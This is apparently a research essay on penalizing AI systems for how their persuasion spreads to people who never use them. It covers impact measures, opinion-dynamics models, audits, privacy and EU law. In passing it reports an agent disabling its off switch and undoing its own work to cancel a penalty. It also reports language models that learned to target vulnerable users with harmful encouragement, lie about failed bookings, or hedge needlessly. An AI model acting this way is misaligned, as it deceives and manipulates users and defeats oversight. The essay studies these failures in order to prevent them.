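Anna's father has no history of offers and choices with her chatbot, so the model has no data from which to predict his preferences. A social media platform has more data because it also logs people who read AI-edited posts without using the editing tool. The platform could extend the model to predict these readers' preferences from the posts of the people they follow. The existing model treats each user separately, so it may count the influence of friends who use the same recommender as part of a user's natural drift. That influence would change if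 the company gave everyone a new recommender.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, extend the approach by replacing the penalty with a limit. A system may use only policies that keep its influence on a person's preferences and beliefs within a chosen tolerance. They also explain the problem with a very cautious rule from Carroll's later work, which accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every standard the person might come to hold. Doing nothing always passes that test, so a system following the rule would probably often do nothing. Kanwal and Tran's proposal is a mathematical sketch without experiments, and although they discuss influence across networks, their equations describe only one person.

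### Impact measures and effects that arrive later

Research on side effects began with robots and simple games, where the concern was damage such as a broken vase. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) divides any penalty for side effects into a baseline and a measure of how far the world has moved from it. Its examples of bad baselines also apply surprisingly well to changes in opinion.

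The simplest baseline is the world as it was at the start. In one simulation, an agent with this baseline took a dish off a sushi conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating it would have changed the world. A chatbot with this baseline would have a reason to keep Anna from reading the newspaper article that would have moved her opinion to 0.56.

Another baseline is the world if the agent had never acted. With this baseline, one agent earned a reward for saving a vase from the end of a conveyor belt, then put the vase back to be smashed, which cancelled the penalty. A chatbot could similarly earn its reward for teaching Anna about reactors, then talk her out of what she had learned.

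To avoid both problems, Krakovna and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing at that step. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) confirms that inaction baselines are still common in this field. But a single-step comparison misses later effects. If the chatbot persuades Anna on Monday and she talks to her father on Saturday, Saturday's comparison starts from a world in which she has already changed her mind. Her father's shift is then part of the baseline, so the penalty doesn't count it.

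*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) calculates how much the single-step comparison can understate a penalty. In its example, an agent can disable its off switch two steps before a shutdown. The penalty for doing so should be 1 ÷ (1 − γ), where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later step. At the paper's usual γ of 0.996, that is 250, but the single-step comparison gives 1.

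Both papers address this problem with rollouts, which simulate what happens next. The developer simulates one future in which the agent acted and another in which it did not, keeping the agent inactive in both from then on. In the chatbot example, Anna has dinner with her father in both futures but has the chatbot's answer in only one. The difference in his opinion after dinner is the effect of that answer.

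So impact measures can count people the system never observes, if someone supplies a model of how users pass opinions on to them. Krakovna and colleagues had a perfect simulator of a small grid, and they acknowledge that the exact version of their measure is impractical in anything more complex.

Their ways of measuring change are less useful here than their baselines. Relative reachability is the average loss in how easily the agent can still reach other states of the world:

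*relative reachability penalty = average over all states of max(reachability from the baseline − reachability now, 0)*

If the chatbot could easily persuade Anna's father back, his change of mind would add little or nothing to the penalty. Attainable utility preservation, the measure in Turner and colleagues' paper, instead adds up the changes in the agent's ability to pursue a list of other goals. It can work with randomly chosen goals, because breaking a vase interferes with many of them. But the father's opinion of nuclear power probably has very little effect on what the chatbot can do, so it makes more sense to keep the rollouts and measure opinions directly.

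### Agents that weigh other people's rewards

A different approach counts what happens to other people directly. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, add the expected future rewards of others to the agent's own:

*agent's score = α₁ × its own reward + α₂ × the expected future reward of others*

The agent can account for those others without knowing who they are. It needs only a list of plausible people, with a probability for each and an estimate of how well each would do after the agent has acted.

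In one of their simulations, two agents had to share a key. The first agent lost 1 point by returning it, which saved the second agent 90. The first agent started returning the key once the weight α₂ exceeded 1/90, so a very small weight on others can prevent harm that an agent can avoid at little loss to itself. At weights above 1, the first agent waited while the other used the key first.

*Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) applies the same idea to beliefs. In its simulated kitchen, a person cannot see what a robot does but later acts on their beliefs about the room. The floor is wet, and the robot's shortest path would knock over the warning sign. With an ordinary reward, the robot takes that path and the person slips. With the added term, the robot goes round the sign, so it loses 2 points but the person avoids losing 10.

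This work is relevant to Anna's father because the robot influences someone who never interacts with it. But the researchers wrote the person's behaviour by hand, and they note that real beliefs are mostly unobservable. The reward also penalizes a false belief only if the belief makes the person worse off. One voter's mistaken view of nuclear power rarely makes that voter worse off, even if a million such mistakes would change national policy. A chatbot trained in this way could therefore receive almost no penalty for political persuasion. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to people with differing values, which makes it fairer but doesn't solve this problem.

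Penalties for language models are still rare. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents when evaluating them, not when training them. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) comes close to the case of an absent third party. Its AI agents did favours for one another that sometimes harmed a team that wasn't present. A penalty cut the share of trap requests that led to harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also cut the share of favours granted overall from 77.5% to 70.5%. The researchers could count the harm because it showed up in software tests, but no test measures the opinions of Anna's father after dinner.

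### Five ways to write the penalty

The table lists five options. Here Δ is the shift the AI causes in a user's starting opinion, measured against the baseline, and *T* is that user's total influence on everyone's final opinions. The vertical bars mean a shift counts equally in either direction.

| Option | Formula | What the developer has to observe | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users only | *c* × sum of \|Δ\| over users | Users' opinions, or logs and a model of users | Spread to non-users; edited text |
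| Users weighted by total influence | *c* × sum of *T* × \|Δ\| over users | The same, plus who listens to whom and how stubborn they are | Edited text; opposite pushes that cancel |
| Simulated population | *c* × sum over everyone of \|final opinion with AI − final opinion without AI\| | Enough data to set up and check an opinion model | Anything the model leaves out |
| Measured overall effect | *c* × number of people × \|average with AI − average without AI\| | Opinions in a randomized experiment that includes non-users | Shifts in opposite directions; which answers caused the change |
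| Cap on one-off bias | \|average opinion in output − average opinion in input\| ≤ *b* | Texts before and after editing | Persuasion in conversation; who reads the text |

Only the first has been published as a training penalty. Carroll and colleagues proposed it for recommenders, with their own distance in place of |Δ|. The other four are built from published parts. Total influence comes from the Friedkin–Johnsen model. The simulated population combines the rollouts used in impact measures with the simulations by Tsirtsis and colleagues, who calculated how editing bias spreads but did not train a system to reduce it. The overall effect comes from the statistics of experiments with interference, and the one-off bias also comes from Tsirtsis and colleagues. No one appears to have trained an AI system with any of these four.

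The simulated population is the most flexible option. It can include a chatbot that Anna consults every week, which the weighted rule handles badly because there is no single push to multiply. Out, Tu and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Impact of External Sources on the Friedkin-Johnsen Model* that a source that never changes its position has much more influence than one that adjusts its position as people do. A simulation directly gives the total rise in the three people's final opinions, which was 0.154 in the earlier example where Anna divided her listening between her father and a chatbot that always argued for 0.90.

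Measuring the overall effect doesn't require an opinion model. If an experiment finds that a chatbot raises the average opinion in a town of 10,000 people by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, the total change is 400. This total includes changes in people who never used the chatbot and changes that spread by routes nobody thought to model. But it is available only months after the conversations that caused it, and it covers the system's policy as a whole, meaning how the system responds to all its users.

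The cap is the easiest to enforce because it applies to the text itself. *RLVP* (2026) recommends penalizing a concrete action that the developer can verify and keeping the task reward as the main reason for finishing the task. A penalty that followed this advice cut an AI agent's destructive actions to a sixth, and the agent issued more productive commands. An edit that turns a mild post into an enthusiastic one is fairly close to a concrete, verifiable action, unlike a change in a reader's opinion.

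To choose the cap, the developer divides the largest acceptable final shift by the editing multiplier. If 90% of each opinion survives editing and stubbornness is 0.3, the multiplier is 1.89, so keeping the final shift below 0.01 requires a cap of about 0.005. If stubbornness is 0.88, as the best estimate from Uganda suggests, a cap of 0.074 is enough. A developer who doesn't know how stubborn people are can use the largest multiplier the formula allows, 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10, and set the cap at 0.001. But an opinion classifier may not be accurate enough to measure a bias that small.

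### The three-person chain

The chain of Anna, her father and his colleague shows how much these options can differ. As before, everyone has a stubbornness of 0.5, which gives Anna and the colleague a total influence of 0.83 each and the father 1.33. The table leaves out the strength *c* and assumes that the developer measures users straight after they use the AI.

| What the AI does | Users only | Weighted by total influence | Simulated population | Measured overall effect |
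|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes Anna up by 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Pushes her father up by 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.267 |
| Pushes Anna up by 0.2 and the colleague down by 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.333 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Adds 0.1 to every opinion Anna writes | 0 | 0 | 0.067 | 0.067 |

The first two rows differ only in whom the AI persuades. The users-only penalty is the same for both, although persuading the father changes opinions 60% more in total. The penalty for Anna is also slightly too large when the developer measures her opinion immediately, and would be too small if the developer waited until opinions had settled.

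The third row shows why the weighted rule gives an upper bound. The rule counts 0.83 × 0.2 for each of the two pushes, or 0.333 in total. Anna ends 0.1 higher and the colleague 0.1 lower, while the father doesn't move because they pull him equally in opposite directions, so the actual total change is only 0.2. The rule adds up the sizes of the pushes before they can cancel, so if the model and its weights are correct, it can overstate the total change but never understate it.

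An upper bound may be acceptable here. A chatbot that tells everyone they are right would make supporters more supportive and opponents more opposed, and a developer might accept penalizing that too heavily. The measured overall effect, by contrast, would be zero in this case, even though the opinions of two of the three people have changed. To detect such changes, the developer has to measure supporters and opponents separately, or check whether opinions have spread further apart.

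The last row shows the editing tool from the earlier example. Both rules based on users' opinions give zero for this tool, so a company that offers editing has to use a simulation, an experiment or a cap, whatever it does about its chatbot.

Some developers may want a larger penalty for changing people who never chose to use the system. They can split the total change into that of the person pushed and that of everyone else, then give non-users more weight. Of the 0.167 that results from pushing Anna, 0.117 is her own lasting change and 0.05 is other people's. If non-users counted double, the penalty would be 0.217. For a push on the father, his own change and other people's are 0.133 each, so the penalty would be 0.4.

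### When the developer cannot see the network

An AI company usually doesn't know who listens to whom, but it doesn't need to if everyone is equally stubborn and the columns of the influence matrix *W* sum to 1. The column condition means that the weights placed on each person's opinion, including any weight they place on their own current opinion, add up to 1. Under these two conditions, every person's total influence is exactly 1.

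To see why, add up everyone's shifts once opinions have settled. Each person's shift is λ times the shift in their starting opinion plus (1 − λ) times the weighted shifts of the people they listen to. When the columns sum to 1, adding those weighted shifts across everyone gives the total shift again. If *S* is the total final shift and *P* the total push,

*S* = λ*P* + (1 − λ)*S*, so *S* = *P*

A developer in this position can weight every user equally at 1 and ignore the network. If all the pushes go the same way, the penalty on users' starting opinions already equals the total change across the population, so adding a separate amount for non-users would count part of the change twice. This gives only the total, and the developer still can't say how much of the change ends up among non-users.

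Out and colleagues use a version of the model that gives the same result under a different condition. In their version, each tie is equally strong in both directions, and each person's starting opinion has a weight of 1 alongside the strengths of their ties. The sum of final opinions then equals the sum of starting opinions, whatever the shape of the network. If the chain followed this version with ties of strength 1, the father would have a stubbornness of 1/3 instead of 1/2, because he has two people to listen to. A push of 0.2 would add 0.2 to the penalty whether it landed on him or on Anna. Whether well-connected people need a larger weight therefore depends on whether they are easier to influence, which a developer could test in a survey.

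The equal weights are wrong when influence runs mostly one way, as from a celebrity to her followers. *Opinion Optimization in Directed Social Networks* (2023) describes the model for such networks, where each final opinion is still a weighted average of starting opinions, but some people's starting opinions have far more total weight than others'. Suppose a woman with 100 followers listens to nobody, and each follower gives her opinion the same weight as their own starting opinion. Her total influence is 1 + 100 × 0.5 = 51, and each follower's is 0.5. A penalty with equal weights would penalize the AI equally for persuading her and for persuading any one follower.

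Equal weights also no longer follow when people are hostile to each other. *Friedkin-Johnsen Model for Opinion Dynamics on Signed Graphs* (2024) lets people move towards the opposite of an opponent's opinion. If the father and the colleague were opponents in Out and colleagues' version of the chain, a push of 0.2 on Anna would raise her opinion by 0.125 and her father's by 0.05 but lower the colleague's by 0.025. These changes add up to 0.15, but ignoring their signs, the total is still 0.2.

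Even without a map, a developer can put limits on the average weight of its users. Average total influence across a whole population is 1, and with equal stubbornness nobody's can be lower than λ, since people keep at least that share of their own starting opinion. If a share *p* of the population uses the system, it follows that

*users' average total influence lies between λ and [1 − λ(1 − p)] ÷ p*

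If 10% of people are users and stubbornness is 0.88, the average weight must lie between 0.88 and 2.08. If stubbornness is 0.44, the range widens to between 0.44 and 6.04. A weight of 1 is a sensible starting point if users are typical of the population. If they are unusually talkative or well known, the developer should use a higher weight, which could need to be as high as the upper limit.

### Effects that take time

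A system needs its reward during training, but Anna may not see her father until weeks after the conversation. The developer can either predict the shift in his opinion immediately with a rollout, which relies on a model, or wait and apply the penalty later.

Each rollout needs an end date, which depends on how quickly opinions settle. For AI editing, Tsirtsis and colleagues prove that the largest gap between any opinion and its final value shrinks each round to at most *m* × (1 − λ) of its previous size, where *m* is the share of an opinion that survives editing and λ is the stubbornness of the least stubborn person. With *m* at 0.9 and λ at 0.3, no more than 10% of the gap is left after five rounds. If a few people had a stubbornness of only 0.1, it would take 11 rounds to guarantee the same result. With one round of conversation a month, that is nearly a year, longer than most developers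 would want to run an experiment.

Discounting can remove non-users from the penalty. In Krakovna and colleagues' rollouts, each step counts slightly less than the one before. When the chatbot pushes Anna up by 0.2, her father and the colleague together are 0.05 higher from the first round of conversation onwards. A discount factor of 0.9 per round reduces their contribution to the penalty only to 0.045. But many systems count each message as a step. If the chatbot handled 1,000 messages between Anna's conversation and her dinner, a discount of 1% per message would make the penalty count her father's shift at less than a ten-thousandth of its size. The developer should therefore discount by calendar time, if at all.

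Changes in opinion also fade. A developer who cares about an election next month should penalize the shift expected on election day. For general influence on public opinion, adding up the shift over time makes more sense, so that a change of 0.10 that lasts a week is penalized less than a change of 0.02 that lasts a year. In Anna's case, the measure could be the average shift over the following 12 months.

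Alamdari and colleagues point out that their agent may have a reason never to finish its task, because its effects on others are counted only when it finishes. Similarly, a chatbot penalized only at the end of a conversation could learn to prolong conversations. Spreading the penalty over the messages avoids this.

### Dividing the charge among conversations

Suppose the town of 10,000 has 5,000 users who hold ten conversations each, and the measured change is 400. Dividing that change equally gives each of the 50,000 conversations a penalty of 0.008. A conversation in which someone asked for a soup recipe then gets the same penalty as one in which someone heard an hour of arguments about reactors. The system can learn very little from equal penalties, except perhaps to hold fewer conversations.

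Applying such a measurement to the whole policy works better. The developer tests two or three versions of the chatbot in different towns and keeps the one with the highest task reward minus penalty. This requires no division, but each comparison takes a full experiment, and training a model involves far more comparisons than anyone could run in towns.

As a compromise, the developer can take the total from the experiment and use a model only to divide it among conversations. The model predicts the change from each conversation, and the developer scales the predictions so that they sum to the measured total. If the predictions sum to 250 and the experiment finds 400, the developer multiplies each by 1.6. A conversation about soup with a predicted effect of zero then receives no penalty, and one about reactors with a predicted effect of 0.05 receives a penalty of 0.08.

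The predictions can come from rerunning the simulation with one answer removed. *The Helpful Agent Problem* found it useful to trace effects to their causes in a similar way in software. When the researchers traced a broken test to the exact code that caused it and told the agents, the agents could keep doing favours but choose safer ways to do them. Knowing which answer caused a shift in opinion could likewise let a chatbot explain nuclear power in a more balanced way instead of refusing to discuss it.

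A penalty's definition of side effects can leave out opinions. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines each action's side effects by comparison with doing nothing, and its list of things an action can affect includes communications with third parties. An agent's email to Anna's father would count, but generating text is not a side effect by itself, so an answer that Anna reads and then repeats to him would probably not be penalized.

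In an averaging model, the effects of separate answers add up to the total, so the order in which the developer removes them doesn't matter, but in a model with thresholds it does. If the father signs a petition only when both Anna and the colleague have signed, removing either conversation removes his signature. Penalizing each conversation for the whole signature therefore counts it twice. If the developer instead adds the conversations one at a time, the second receives the whole penalty. Averaging over both orders gives each conversation half the penalty, which game theorists call its Shapley value.

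### How to charge for what nobody knows

The estimates of spillover in earlier sections varied by a factor of ten or more, so a penalty based on the best guess alone could be badly wrong. Alamdari and colleagues offer a cautious alternative, a version of their reward that uses the worst outcome on a list of plausible ones. For opinions, the developer would run several models and base the penalty on the largest change any of them predicts.

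In the earlier bounded-confidence example, the chatbot moved Anna by 0.1, and the three people's final opinions changed by 0.5 in total. If the same three people instead followed the Friedkin–Johnsen model, with equal stubbornness and equal listening, the total would be 0.1. An analyst who thought the two models equally likely would set the penalty at their average, 0.3, while the worst-case rule would set it at 0.5. The worst-case rule is safer, but with enough models on the list, the penalty for any political answer would be so large that the chatbot would stop giving political answers. The list should include only models that fit the available data reasonably well.

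Random error pushes penalties upwards, because the formulas ignore the direction of a change. If a chatbot has no effect and an experiment has a standard error of 0.01, the size of the estimated effect will still average about 0.008. In a town of 10,000, that would produce an average penalty of about 80. Simulations have the same problem, so the developer should average each person's change over many runs before taking its absolute value.

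Uncertainty also affects the choice of *c*. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a strict penalty and relaxing it until the system becomes useful. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, note that this family of methods had no principled way to choose the strength and no guarantee about how often harm would occur. Their method adjusts the strength after each observed outcome:

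*new strength = old strength + step size × (loss − target)*

The loss can be 1 when the system does something unacceptable and 0 when it doesn't. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.5, each violation raises the penalty's strength by 0.45 and each clean outcome lowers it by 0.05, so nine clean outcomes balance one violation. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of violations can't exceed the target, because a strong enough penalty always makes the system fall back on a safe default. In their tests on software tasks and text-based games, the actual rates closely matched the targets.

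The guarantee covers only losses that somebody observes. A developer could count a violation whenever a quarterly experiment found an overall effect above some limit, but ten experiments would take two and a half years, and by then the company would have replaced the model several times. For effects on non-users, the method is more practical with a quick substitute, such as the measured bias of edited posts, and occasional experiments to check that the substitute still tracks the effects on people like Anna's father.

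## How the penalty fails and how to check it

Training pushes a system towards whatever scores well, so if the penalty is based on a wrong estimate of how opinions spread, the system can learn to exploit the error. Poor data or a wrong model of that spread will make the penalty too large or too small even for a system that exploits nothing.

### Errors in the network and the model

A penalty weighted by total influence depends on the developer's record of who listens to whom. Suppose the record for the chain of three lacks the tie between Anna's father and his colleague, who talk only at work. With a stubbornness of 0.5, the father's total influence is then calculated as 1 instead of 1.33, and Anna's as 1 instead of 0.83, so the penalty is 25% too low for persuading him and 20% too high for persuading her. Online records probably contain many errors, since they miss dinner-table conversations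 and include followers who never read a post.

To test the record, the developer can shuffle the ties at random and rerun the model. If the shuffled network predicts friends' measured shifts just as well, equal weights would work as well as the record. If the real ties predict better, the developer can ask a small sample of users whom they discuss the topic with, correct for the errors this reveals, and see how much the penalty changes.

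The wrong opinion model can even predict the wrong direction of spillover, as in the bounded-confidence example, where the chatbot pushed Anna down and her father ended up higher. This matters most if the developer tries to cancel a predicted spillover by making the chatbot lean the other way, because the correction could add to the error. The warning sign is that friends' opinions move away from users' opinions. The developer should not make this correction until a survey has confirmed the predicted direction, both for friends who start with similar opinions and for friends who start far apart.

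### Persuading people who look isolated

When the charge depends on total influence, a system can reduce the charge by persuading people with low ratings. Suppose that moving anyone by 0.2 earns a task reward of 0.2, and that *c* is 1. The charge for persuading Anna is 0.167, so the system gains 0.033. The charge for persuading her father is 0.267, so the system loses 0.067. Training would teach the system to persuade people like Anna but not people like her father.

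The penalty is partly meant to be smaller for persuading someone like Anna, because her change of opinion spreads less. But people can look isolated because their conversations leave no record, like a woman who has no social media accounts but chairs her residents' association. Even when the ratings are right, a smaller penalty for persuading lonely people is hard to defend.

Language models can learn to single out a small group. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct to earn approval from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drug use. Some approved when it encouraged them to give in, while the rest approved of sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded this encouragement, the model learned to recognize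 them from cues about their character and encouraged them to give in, while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

Standard tests did not detect this. When 2% of users were susceptible, the model's scores for flattery and toxicity were no different from before training. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data worked somewhat better, but a booking assistant that had learned to lie about failed bookings stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking instead.

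These models are now very old, the users were simulated, and the reward was approval, with no penalty for spread. So the experiment can't show how often current models would target people this way. But a penalty that varies from user to user creates a similar incentive, and newer models can presumably infer more about a person from a conversation.

Averages can hide such targeting. If 2% of users move by 0.3 and nobody else moves, the average shift is only 0.006. The developer should look at the largest individual shifts and check whether they cluster among people with low ratings. Williams and colleagues also advise inspecting conversations from the training data, because ordinary test questions may lack the cues that trigger the behaviour. A simple remedy is to keep every user's weight at 1 or above. The penalty for persuading Anna would then be 0.2, which cancels the reward.

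### Discouraging conversation

A chatbot can also reduce its measured spillover by making users less likely to discuss the topic with others. In the earlier estimate, a user whose opinion moved by 0.10 had a 50% chance of raising the topic with each of her three contacts, whose opinions moved by 0.03 in total. If the chatbot cut that chance to 10%, her contacts' opinions would move by only 0.006 in total, and the penalty would fall from 0.13*c* to 0.106*c* even though her own opinion had changed just as much. The chatbot might do this by hinting that her family wouldn't understand, or by giving arguments too tangled to repeat.

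The user would then lose conversations that might have changed her mind back. If this is happening, users would report fewer conversations about the topic while their own opinions shift as much as before. The developer can remove the incentive by calculating spillover from how often people talked before they had the chatbot. Any drop in conversation should count as a separate harm, particularly since the experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests that AI use may already reduce social contact.

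### Penalizing true corrections

A penalty on all opinion change also penalizes corrections. It may penalize them more than falsehoods, because Costello and colleagues found that people were more willing to post after a debunking conversation than after one promoting a conspiracy theory. Suppose a chatbot corrects a false rumour about a reactor leak, which moves Anna by 0.20, and she tells ten people, who move by 0.02 each. The total change is 0.40. If the chatbot convinced her of the rumour instead and she told only two people, the total would be 0.24, so training would favour convincing her of the rumour.

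If this is happening, the chatbot will hedge or refuse more often on questions with well-established answers, and its users' beliefs will become less accurate. One remedy is to change the baseline to the opinion Anna would hold after reading an accurate, balanced summary. If the summary would have moved her from 0.50 to 0.57 and the chatbot moved her to 0.60, the penalty would count only the remaining 0.03.

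But whoever writes the summary then decides which changes are harmless. That is tolerable for facts anyone can check, such as whether a reactor leaked, but much less so for opinions, such as whether the region should build a reactor. The developer should publish the summaries so people on both sides can object.

### Several systems at once

If five companies' products each move public opinion in the same direction by just under 0.01, together they could move it by almost 0.05 without any company breaking its limit. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from different families had largely similar editing biases, possibly because developers train them on overlapping data, so such effects may well add up.

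One sign of this is a large difference in opinion between otherwise similar communities with and without AI, even though each company's tests show almost no effect. No company can fix the problem alone, so a regulator or research institute would have to withhold several systems from the same randomly chosen communities and measure the systems' joint effect. Until then, companies could publish their products' output bias on each topic so that others can add up the figures.

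### Acting on a wide range

The projected shift depends heavily on how stubborn people are, even for a single product that exploits none of these gaps. The table applies the editing multiplier derived earlier to a tool that everyone uses, with a one-off bias of 0.02. The last row uses the best estimate of stubbornness from the Ugandan villages.

| Stubbornness | Final shift if 90% of each opinion survives editing | Final shift if 50% survives |
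|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.033 |
| 0.3 | 0.038 | 0.022 |
| 0.6 | 0.0125 | 0.010 |
| 0.88 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

A designer should first check whether the uncertainty affects the decision. If the largest acceptable shift is 0.10, the tool passes in every row. If the limit is 0.03, the tool with 90% survival fails when stubbornness is 0.3 or less and passes when it is 0.6 or more.

In that case, reducing the bias is usually better than arguing about stubbornness. The final shift is proportional to the one-off bias, so cutting the bias from 0.02 to 0.006 would reduce even the worst figure in the table to less than 0.03. The designer can do this without knowing anything about the population.

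If the bias is hard to reduce, the penalty shouldn't simply use the middle estimate of stubbornness. With 90% survival, and stubbornness equally likely to be 0.1, 0.3 or 0.6, the average shift is 0.048, about a quarter more than the shift of 0.038 when stubbornness is 0.3. The average is higher because low stubbornness increases the shift by more than high stubbornness reduces it.

The range can also change which of two tools is better. Suppose a second tool preserves only half of each opinion and has a one-off bias of 0.03. At a stubbornness of 0.1, it shifts opinion by 0.049, less than the 0.095 for the tool that preserves 90%. At 0.6, it shifts opinion by 0.015, more than the other tool's 0.0125. A developer choosing between them has to measure stubbornness, or at least find out whether it is above or below the level at which both tools shift opinion equally.

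### An audit in five steps

An audit tests the projection on people whose answers the developer didn't use to build it. A team separate from the one that trains the system should run the audit.

1. **Record a prediction.** Before release, the developer writes down how far users and non-users will move on each topic, with a direction and a range, and deposits the prediction with an outsider. It also names a simple forecast that the model has to beat, such as no spillover at all.
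2. **Hold out some communities.** A lottery decides which regions or workplaces get the product later. They should be places where people talk mostly to one another.
3. **Survey non-users.** The auditors question the same random sample of people in both groups of communities before release and a few months later. People who decline a product differ from those who adopt it, so the first survey should ask who expects to use it. The auditors can then compare people who said no in both groups. They should also ask about a topic on which the developer predicts no effect, to catch changes with other causes.
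4. **Compare.** The auditors check the difference between the two groups against the recorded range, and report the result even if it is embarrassing.
5. **Revise.** The developer changes the model or the penalty and makes a new prediction for different communities.

In an invented example, auditors use 40 regions, hold out half of them, and survey 500 likely non-users in each region twice. Opinions have a standard deviation of 0.25, each person's two answers have a correlation of 0.8, and changes in regional averages for unrelated reasons have a standard deviation of 0.01. The difference between the two groups of regions then has a margin of error of about ±0.008.

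Suppose a random 60% of people in the release regions use the tool with 90% survival. The model predicts that non-users' opinions there will move by 0.070 if stubbornness is 0.1, 0.025 if it is 0.3, and 0.008 if it is 0.6. The audit could easily distinguish the first two cases, but the last would be hard to tell from zero. A result near zero would still rule out the worst projections. Everyday chatbot use may have an even smaller effect, in which case the audit would mainly provide an upper limit.

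### The privacy of people who never signed up

To calculate total influence precisely, a company would have to know whom Anna talks to, how much her father trusts her and how easily he changes his mind about politics. He never agreed to let the company collect this information. A file showing which people are influential and easy to persuade would also be useful to anyone who wanted to manipulate them.

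European data-protection law gives political opinions extra protection as a special category of data. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, lets more AI companies process such data to detect and correct bias, but only exceptionally and where strictly necessary. It covers biases that endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. A company would have trouble using it to justify mapping who persuades whom about nuclear power.

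The map would also add little accuracy in most cases. In the chain of three, using equal weights would cause only the same errors as the missing tie. In the table above, changing stubbornness from 0.1 to 0.6 changes the result by a factor of almost eight. Weights matter much more for people with huge audiences, but their follower counts are often public.

Checking output bias takes fewer resources and needs no information about anyone's friends. Tsirtsis and colleagues audited Grok's explanations using only 78 public posts, X's published prompt and paid access to the model. They removed the prompt's guidelines one at a time and found the line behind the pro-life bias. They also found that asking for context and backstory made answers more neutral, while asking for scientific studies made them less neutral. An outsider can run the same test on any published prompt.

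An output check can't show whether anyone changed their mind, and it can miss targeting if every test question comes from the same generic simulated user. Testers should ask the same questions in the role of many different users, including lonely and gullible ones. Checking every version's outputs and occasionally surveying volunteers and their consenting friends would give most developers what they need, so mapping everyone else's relationships is hard to justify.

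### Is the spread the AI's responsibility?

There is a serious case against penalizing an AI system for what its users say to others. Anna chose to repeat the argument, and her father was free to reject it. We don't blame teachers for every opinion their former pupils pass on to their families. A penalty for spread also treats persuasive conversation as pollution, and it is largest for ideas that people find worth discussing. A chatbot trained this way might become useless for the questions citizens need help with.

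On the other side, a penalty in training estimates consequences rather than assigning blame, and consequences can be predictable in total even when every individual is free. A company can know that a million users will talk to somebody without knowing whether Anna will talk to her father. One chatbot can give millions of people the same slant, while a teacher reaches a few dozen pupils a year. Anna's father can't take the chatbot's slant into account, because the argument seems to him to come from his daughter.

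The case for penalizing spread is strongest when the AI's part is hidden or its claims are false, and weakest when a user openly passes on an accurate, balanced answer from the AI. Anna, for example, may not notice that an editing tool has strengthened her post, and her readers have no way of knowing. A developer could measure the effect of hiding the AI's part by telling a random half of listeners where an argument came from. If those listeners change their opinions much less than the others do, the spread depended partly on not knowing the source, and the developer should penalize that part in full. The developer should still measure all of the spread, including any it decides not to penalize.

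### Rules that look past the user

European law already covers some effects on people who never use an AI system. The European Union's *Article 5*, part of the AI Act, bans systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The harm can be to "that person, another person or group of persons". The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, according to Inhumain's *EU AI Act Prohibited Practices*. An amending regulation, in force from 27 July 2026 according to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), added bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material but did not change the wording on manipulation.

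The ban would rarely cover ordinary opinion change. For the ban to apply, the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* require a prohibited technique, a substantial distortion of behaviour, significant harm and a plausible causal link between them. They exclude lawful persuasion. The ban could apply if a chatbot deceived Anna about her father's medicine and she gave him a dangerous dose, but it almost certainly wouldn't if she moved his opinion on nuclear power by 0.02.

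The ban can apply even if a company doesn't intend the manipulation. The European Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because they game the human feedback used in training, much as in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. Recital 29, which explains the European Union's ban, also includes harms that build up over time. But it makes an allowance for distortion caused by outside factors that a company couldn't reasonably foresee or control. A company that has measured its spillover can hardly call it unforeseeable, so the allowance gives companies a reason not to measure it.

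Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that European law mostly does not cover biased editing. They describe the AI Act as not yet in force, but according to the European Union, it entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its provisions applying in stages. Their main point still holds because the Act's disclosure rule for AI-written text on matters of public interest exempts text that a person has reviewed and taken editorial responsibility for. The Act's duties for people who use AI systems also exclude personal, non-professional use, so Anna can publish her edited post without a label.

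The final version of the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), dated 10 July 2025, is for developers of general-purpose models. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers beliefs as well as behaviour. It lists harmful manipulation among four risks that signatories must assess, and its definition of harmful manipulation includes "targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". Signatories must also model how the harm could arise, leave a safety margin for uncertainty and monitor their models after release. An estimate of spillover would fit well into this work.

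But the definition refers to "strategic distortion", so a company could argue that an accidental lean doesn't count, and the chapter doesn't specifically require surveys of non-users. Signing the code is also optional. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the underlying legal duties apply from 2 August 2025 and enforcement starts on 2 August 2026. Companies' own rules can be narrower. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a threshold for harmful manipulation that covers changes in beliefs and behaviour only "in direct human-AI interactions", which leaves out Anna's father.

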